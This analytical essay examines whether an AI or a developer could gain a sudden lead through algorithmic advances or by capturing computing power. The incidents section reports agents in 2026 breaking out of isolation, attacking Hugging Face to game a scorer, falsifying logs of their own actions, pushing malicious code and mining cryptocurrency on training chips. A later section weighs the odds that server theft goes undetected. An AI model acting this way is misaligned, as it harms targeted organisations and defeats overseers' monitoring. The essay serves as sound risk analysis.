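AI researchers can estimate how much one component contributes to a language model by removing it, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it performs. Nobody can test Brunel's ideas for the *Great Eastern* this way, because that would mean rebuilding the ship with one of them missing.

### Measuring one change at a time

Researchers usually measure the size of an advance by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training to reach a certain error, but only 4 × 10¹⁸ with a new component, that component multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by 1.5. Researchers repeat the comparison with different amounts of training compute, because a change may help a big model more than a small one.

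Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. One at a time, they swapped out the modern components of a small transformer, such as the rule for adjusting parameters during training and the method for tracking word order. A few components improved efficiency by a factor of nearly 2, and most by a factor of less than 1.5.

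The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate measurements predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an older design, but a model with all the changes had only a 7.9-fold advantage, which is a third less on a logarithmic scale. If other improvements overlap as much, ten improvements worth a factor of 1.5 each would give about a 15-fold gain, not the 58-fold gain predicted by multiplying them.

### Two advances that supplied most of the gain

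Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers without most later refinements, all at several sizes. The two kinds of transformer improved with computing power at nearly the same rate. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one.

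The other large advance was a better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law implied that developers should use most of any extra compute for bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. Their rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained, changes only the ratio between the two. The two rules work about equally well at the small model sizes Kaplan's group tested, and the benefit of Chinchilla scaling appears only in larger models.

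Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the explained gain. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and may come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the estimates.

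This is much more uneven than Hanson's picture of many modest innovations suggests. But the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at a budget about a million times smaller than 2023 budgets. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent either way, the two big changes still supplied most of the gain.

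The comparison also uses a plain LSTM as its baseline, although translation systems had combined LSTMs with attention, the transformer's central mechanism, since 2014. Developers were therefore already getting some of the benefit before the transformer appeared in 2017.

### What scale-dependence means for a small team

A gain that grows with scale has a simple mathematical source. Suppose the removable part of the error falls as C^(−b) with the old method and as C^(−a) with the new one. To match a new-method model trained with computing power C, the old method needs an amount proportional to C^(a/b), so

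gain ∝ C^(a/b − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but if a is larger than b, it keeps rising as budgets rise, even without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year because training budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the advantage is proportional to the budget raised to the power of roughly 0.35, so each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the advantage by about 2.2.

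A team with a ten-thousandth of a leading laboratory's budget would get about 24 times less advantage from the same discovery. Together, the transformer and the better training rule give about a 1,300-fold advantage at 2023 budgets, but only about 54-fold for the smaller team. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they counted amounts to perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

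This counts against the idea that a small group with little hardware could use an optimisation of this kind to overtake everybody. The group might not even recognise what it had found, because a method that works superbly at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A group that can afford large experiments is more likely to notice such methods.

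However, captured computers would matter more to such a group. Suppose a laboratory trains with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on the old method, while the small team has the new method and a ten-thousandth of the budget. At the team's scale the new method gives a 54-fold advantage, which leaves the team with less than a hundredth of the laboratory's effective compute. If the team then captures 10,000 times as much computing power, it matches the laboratory's hardware and the method's advantage rises to 1,300-fold. The capture multiplies the team's effective compute, counted in old-method units, by about 240,000. So if the gains from a method grow with scale, combining the two routes increases effective compute by more than the simple product A × C.

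These experiments on language models can't rule out Byrnes's new paradigm. But in eleven years of intensive research, the known improvements together gave small models less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for those Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

### How much efficiency improves in a year

To express an advance in years of progress, we need to know how fast algorithms normally improve. The first estimates came from image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. It also explains that such estimates depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, which makes algorithms seem unimportant, but they may never reach a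 hard one with any practical amount, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. The 22,000-fold figure comes from this estimate. Several later estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a threefold yearly gain from a 2025 study of prices and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Ho's next study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), measured ability by combining many benchmarks and estimated a rate somewhat higher than earlier work but broadly in line with it.

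*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives a much higher figure. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold yearly gain, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold gain in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

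The table converts some of these rates into the time that ordinary progress would take to deliver a tenfold gain.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI's median, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI's weighted average, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 7 months |

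The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI's figures include the training that follows. MIRI also measured "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. Catching up may be easier than advancing, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the large one.

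Benchmarks can also make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter found yearly gains of 16- to 26-fold plausible as a fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions, for instance, and developers tune them harder for popular tests. The commenter also objected that newer models have had reasoning training. The author replied that this counts as algorithmic progress, just as the transformer would have in an earlier period, but agreed that the comparison may be unfair if a model needs far more computation per answer.

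Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly gain from algorithmic progress is several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, much of what people call algorithmic progress is closer to Hanson's accumulated content than to insight into design, and is less likely to arrive all at once.

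Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger transformers built to one design grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. Steady exponential growth in the historical data therefore does not mean that researchers keep finding new improvements.

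Even at 2.8-fold a year, one of the slower rates, a single advance would have to bring a gain of about 30,000-fold to equal ten years of progress, the threshold AI Impacts used for a discontinuity. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage at 2017 budgets was about 77-fold, which equals a little over four years of progress at that rate.

### Reasoning training

The best recent candidate for a crucial optimisation is reasoning training. The developer has a language model write out long working before it answers, then uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen working that leads to correct answers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first well-known models of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training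 computation would have.

Some developers have released similar models with and without extended reasoning, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

| Models | Without extended reasoning | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
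| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |

The first pair is the most informative because the Chinese company DeepSeek built both models on the same pre-trained network. It put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3. By these figures, which exclude salaries and failed experiments, the additional training cost about 5 per cent as much as the original training and produced a large gain. The other pairs are harder to interpret because developers may have changed other things too, and each score is uncertain by several points.

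Reasoning training was probably a crucial optimisation, because it brought so large a gain for so little cost, but it did not produce anything like a takeoff. If training budgets were growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute was growing nearly twelvefold a year, so a tenfold gain was worth about eleven months of progress. A tenfold gain is also far below the 400-fold gain that Greenblatt had in mind for a jump of two years.

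The gain also depended on a strong starting model. DeepSeek found that a smaller model learned more from imitating R1's worked answers than from its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A team that tried reinforcement learning on a much weaker model might have concluded that the method had little value.

Reasoning models also use more computing power per answer, so some of the improvement comes from using more C. This reduces the hardware overhang. If a model writes ten times as much text per answer, the 2.9 million copies in the earlier training-cluster example would answer only as many questions as 290,000 copies that reply directly.

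### The same step measured against several trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a direct way to check whether reasoning models were a discontinuity. It combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch set its scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, according to Globaia.

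In Epoch's September 2026 data, the best score rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 points a year. Then o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024. At the earlier rate, that step of 5.8 points equals nearly two years of progress. At the rate of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives for the period after April 2024, it equals about five months. (An earlier edition of the index had GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.9, which makes little difference.)

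Part of that step was ordinary progress over the twelve weeks between the two releases. The table excludes this progress and shows how o1-preview compares with four trends.

| Trend | Points per year | Position of o1-preview | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 5.1 above | 1.7 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 3.2 above | 3 months |
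| Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, to February 2025 | 6 | 3.2 above | 6 months |
| Epoch's line for reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14 | 1.5 below | none |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the results range from zero to 1.7 years. The last row measures something different, because its trend begins with the reasoning models themselves. It shows that o1-preview was typical of the new series. Half of the models behind Epoch's non-reasoning line also came out after o1-preview. Someone judging in September 2024 could therefore have used only the first two rows, and would have had to decide whether the rapid progress in early 2024 was noise or the start of a faster trend.

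The first row has a long baseline but rests on two models. The 90 per cent interval for o1-preview's score alone, 132.2 to 139.3, is wider than the jump. The jump does not come near ten years on any of these trends.

The lasting change in pace mattered more than the initial jump. The non-reasoning trend, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, which would have taken almost three more years at the old pace. Grace noticed the same pattern of a jump followed by faster progress in older technologies. But reasoning training probably did not cause all of the acceleration. Epoch dates the change to about April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and developers were also putting much more effort into reinforcement learning generally.

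A newer result raises the same problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for that date. This put Fable 5.2 about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend, at the edge of the 90 per cent range that Epoch expected for the next record. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's growing role in AI research could speed up progress, but call the score only one data point. If later models stay above the line, the index still won't show whether people or AI systems found a better method, and only discovery by AI systems could be part of a recursive loop.

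Measurement error is a serious concern at this size. Epoch had just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. A perfect score on a test could imply unlimited ability, so statisticians replace it with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on how much lower the replacement is. This matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

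A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Sudden gains on single benchmarks

Scores on individual benchmarks rise much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games, and people can solve all of its environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent around the time ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

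This looks like a spectacular break, but a benchmark can behave this way while general ability rises steadily. The standard statistical model for combining tests gives each one a difficulty and a steepness s:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

A model's score on a benchmark rises from almost zero to almost 100 per cent as its ability goes from far below the benchmark's difficulty to far above it. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent, is at 155 on Epoch's index, and Astra was at 166 in an early scoring. A curve through those two results puts the benchmark's difficulty at about 165 and predicts 14 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which scored higher. So a rise of eleven points on the index, or about nine months of progress on Epoch's trend, can take scores on a steep benchmark from near zero to well over half.

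Designers of new benchmarks also choose problems that current models fail, so the first scores are low. There is no earlier trend from which to calculate how many years of progress at the previous rate a jump in scores represents.

Astra's other results were less dramatic than its score on ARC-AGI-3, which taken alone would suggest a leap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index, but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

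ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during long tasks. The score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with no change to the model. The software change was small, but the result comes from only one benchmark.

Jumps on narrow tests matter more when the skill tested is dangerous in itself. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that two models had exceeded its trend for cyber tasks. This may mean that progress jumped or that the trend has become steeper. But an AI that captures computers by breaking into them needs cyber skills far more than a high average across all skills.

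### Are abrupt abilities an effect of scoring?

Researchers have argued about similar jumps since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper lists tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the scores of smaller models does not predict such abilities.

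Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in language models' abilities to the way answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model earns credit only if all are right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score rises from 0.6 to 11 to 60 per cent, so a steady improvement in skill looks like a leap. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, most of the abruptness disappeared. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, and they made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

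This is strong evidence that many of the reported jumps are not jumps in what the network has learned. The jumps can still be dangerous. An all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of what an AI can do in the world, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program that almost breaks into a computer doesn't get in.

Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation either. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared them by their error in predicting text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level and then improved, even on smooth measures. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had found that, within a short period of training, transformers form circuits that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. The prediction error shows a visible bump when this happens, so the scoring method can't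 be the cause. That change comes early in training, though, and doesn't suggest that a similar one will happen at human level.

Researchers can also predict some thresholds before models reach them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task they still failed. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it would have otherwise, and in the best cases this let the researchers predict its appearance in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

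The computing power used to train AI models has historically grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, if an ability appears over a tenfold range of computing power, developers take about twenty months to cross that range, even if a graph of ability against computing power looks steep. A developer that suddenly obtained a thousand times as much computing power could cross it in a single training run. That increase would also be far larger than any over which anyone has shown that forecasts of such abilities work.

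## Whether AI systems acquire resources in tests and in the world

An AI that set out to capture computing power would have to earn or steal money, rent computers or break into them, copy itself onto them and keep its access. Researchers have been testing these skills one by one. In the summer of 2026, AI systems also broke into real organisations' computers during tests that their developers had meant to keep contained.

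### What the replication tests measure

The most systematic tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *RepliBench*, introduced in 2025, is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI agent (a language model that can operate a computer) would need to copy itself across the internet. The skills fall into four groups: obtaining the model's weights (the file of the trained network's parameters); obtaining money or computing power; starting copies on new machines; and keeping access to those machines while avoiding human control.

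The second group covers small-scale resource capture. Its tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider, persuading simulated people to hand over money and passing the kind of identity check banks use. AISI ran everything in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where it could.

The best of the seven models that AISI tested for the benchmark's launch scored over 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. This is a lenient standard, because a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

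1 − (1 − p)^10

which exceeds 50 per cent once p is above 6.7 per cent. Such leniency is reasonable for filling in a web form, where failure costs nothing. It is less so for a theft, where one failed attempt may alert a security team.

The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as using a cloud provider's website or making a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success at persuading simulated people to hand over money. They failed the identity check completely, though AISI expected better image generators to change that soon.

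*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of whether agents could earn enough to support themselves, identifies a similar obstacle. An agent has no legal identity, so it can't easily open a bank account and would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Within that limit, an agent may not need much intelligence to earn money, rent servers and copy itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that pay for servers and copy themselves onto them, following only economic settings inherited from their parent. The researchers ran this software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market.

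AISI has also tracked progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI found that the models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at starting copies and keeping access to them. It thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An attempt that had to pass four stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, would succeed 13 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance at each stage, it would succeed 66 per cent of the time.

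A model that passed all of these tasks might still be unable to replicate. AISI claims only that a model which fails some of them probably can't replicate.

Agents have since improved at one of the weak stages, at least in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into a vulnerable machine, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. One open model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but both copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which their developers don't publish.

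A successful copy could go on to attack another machine. Such a chain grows only if each copy produces more than one successor on average, the same condition as in Fermi's reactor. At a 33 per cent success rate, each copy has to try more than three equally vulnerable machines, and at 6 per cent about seventeen. The machines must also be able to run the model. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip that few of the internet's poorly defended computers have. The success rates don't measure how long a copy would last once defenders responded. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control by itself.

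### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

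Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a computer security company, gave a simpler account in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. In her view, the model had decided that the easiest way to pass was to cheat and get the answers from Hugging Face. METR's account is better supported, since its investigators had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable.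 Computing power was not the goal in either account.

There is also no sign that the agents multiplied by capturing computers. Their numbers on the message board rose as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and fell when many runs ended on the 12th. They did capture the use of computing power that OpenAI had already allotted them for separate tasks, and they put it into joint projects that reached milestones no single agent could have reached.

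It remains unclear whether any agent ended up with more computing power than OpenAI had assigned to it. METR's investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

AISI had an incident of its own later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how agents tried to persuade the maintainer of some open-source software to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access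 and switched off some of their safety filters.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. That rate, about one in 47,000, isn't comparable with the one in twelve for AISI's challenge, because Anthropic's models could reach real targets only where somebody had set up the test wrongly. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably treat the targets as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models concluded that its target was real and stopped.

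All these agents were assigned to hack. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report from China, describes a more surprising case, in which an agent's actions had nothing to do with its tasks. The software agent, ROME, was being trained on Alibaba's cloud. Early one morning the cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team training ROME first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. After matching the times of the alerts to the agent's logged actions, they concluded that it had diverted some of the training chips to mining without being instructed to do so.

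The story is more credible than a rumour because the developers reported it themselves, even though it reflected badly on them. But they did not say how many chips the agent used, for how long, or how much it earned. They called the mining an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, but reported no test of that explanation against more mundane ones, such as the agent repeating commands that were common in its training data. Mining also only turns computing power into money, and an AI would still need to turn that money into more computing power. The chips were already being used to train the agent, and the team did not report that the agent used any proceeds to obtain more.

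The security expert Bruce Schneier described such conduct to CBS News as "genie behavior", meaning that the system fulfils a request in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways. On this view, an agent could seize computing power simply because it helped with the task at hand, without any lasting desire for it. Extra computers would have done little to reveal how the ExploitGym scorer worked, so the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence about what agents would do if a shortage of computing power were holding them back.

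### The most that anyone could take

Suppose an AI were both able and inclined to seize computers. A developer that already uses a share s of the world's AI computing power can increase its own by at most

1 / s

by taking all the rest, or tenfold for a developer with 10 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide at that time. The table combines the two sources.

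| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Share of the world total | Most it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 10.9% | 9.2 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 9.9% | 10.1 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7.4% | 13.4 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6.2% | 16.1 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 3.8% | 26.0 times |

These figures are rough. The world total assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If they take six, the total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's limit falls to 6.9 times. With the higher total, Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's own use (1.25 to 2.19 million) puts the limit between 7.3 and 12.8 times. All of these limits are far below the thousands that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

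The limit looks even lower when compared with ordinary growth. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a 9.2-fold gain would take about 19 months. Unlike ordinary growth, though, seizing every AI chip on Earth would also leave rivals with none.

An AI that escaped from its developer would face a much looser limit on growth, because it would start without the developer's computers. If it started on one server with eight H100s, it could in principle multiply its computing power two million times. But its final share of the world's AI computing power matters more than how much it grows. If it captured 1 per cent, it would have 20,000 times what it started with, but still only about an eleventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

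Capturing the poorly defended home computers of the 2008 scenario would also leave an AI system far short of OpenAI's computing power. An H100 can perform around 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a typical home computer manages 10 trillion, a million of them equal 5,000 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's total. A hundred million would equal less than a third. Most of the computing power worth capturing for AI is now in data centres.

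Those data centres belong to a small number of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so acquiring all the rest would only about quadruple its holdings.

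Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. DeepMind depends on its parent company, Google, which had about 4 million H100 equivalents in operation. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, DeepMind's computing power would rise about 2.5-fold without anyone hacking into other computers, but Google's cloud customers and advertising systems would have to do without them.

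### Why less than the whole would be usable

The limit of 1/s assumes that every captured chip is as useful as the ones the developer already has. If only a fraction u of the captured computing power is usable, the gain is

1 + u × (1/s − 1)

For OpenAI, that is 5.1-fold if half is usable and 1.8-fold if a tenth is.

One reason for a low u is that software written for one kind of chip usually needs work before it runs well on another. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips of its own design, Amazon also makes its own, and Huawei supplies part of China's. The H100 equivalent doesn't account for these differences because it compares only peak speeds, not memory or the links between chips. Slow links between scattered sites and too little memory on many machines would reduce the usable amount further, as they do for hijacked home computers.

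A developer may not be able to use all of its computing power for every purpose, even when it holds that power lawfully. Cloud companies run some models on the developer's behalf, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control the machines these companies use or be able to switch them to research.

Theft also has to stay hidden, which gets harder as more servers are taken. Suppose each captured server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attracting attention on any given day. An intruder with 100 servers has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a day unnoticed. With 10,000 servers the chance is 37 per cent, and with 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. In reality the servers' chances of detection would not be independent, because the same weakness might hide all of them and one discovery might expose them all. Most AI chips also have paying users, who would notice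 if their services stopped. The owner of the data centre can then cut off its network or power.

The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence about detection. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour of finding it. The team that trained ROME learned of the mining from a firewall. But Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. At OpenAI, agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all small in scale. Monitoring an agent's own logs is therefore less secure than monitoring network traffic or electricity use, which the agent would have to falsify separately.

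### Buying computing power instead

Lawful spending has so far secured far more computing power than any theft. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. This is close to the "resource bonanza" that Yudkowsky imagined an AI finding.

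But AI companies turn money into computing power more slowly than they receive it. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in a quarter, while its spending on computing power was expected to double between the first quarter and the second, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Even if that spending kept doubling every quarter and prices stayed the same, a tenfold increase in computing power would take ten months.

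Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as supply tightened. New chips also take weeks or months to install after delivery, and they need electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to reach the "low double digits" in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, it needs about ten more, enough to power about eight million average American homes.

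The fastest way around these limits is to take over computers that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from xAI, now SpaceXAI. It was to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. On the end-of-2025 figures, Colossus 1 alone would raise Anthropic's computing power by a quarter and halve xAI's. Anthropic's lead over xAI would grow from about 2 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1, although both companies were also adding capacity elsewhere. A contract can thus shift computing power from one competitor to another much as a theft would, but with the owner's consent.

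Epoch AI expects such concentration to continue. If the two leading companies have a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Spending on AI hardware and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double this spending every year for the companies' computing power to keep quadrupling, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The lawful route can therefore produce a large shift within a few years, but it is hard to see how it could produce one within weeks.

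Companies, not their models, control this kind of capture. Managers sign the leases and decide how many chips go to research and how many to customers. This has little effect on the size of a lead, because a model gets the same advantage from ten times as many computers whether its owner provides them or it steals them. But it matters a great deal for who holds the lead, since an owner who rented the computers for a model can also take them away.

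## How long a sudden lead would last

A sudden lead matters strategically only until others match it. Rivals can copy a crucial optimisation, but capturing a computer denies it to everyone else.

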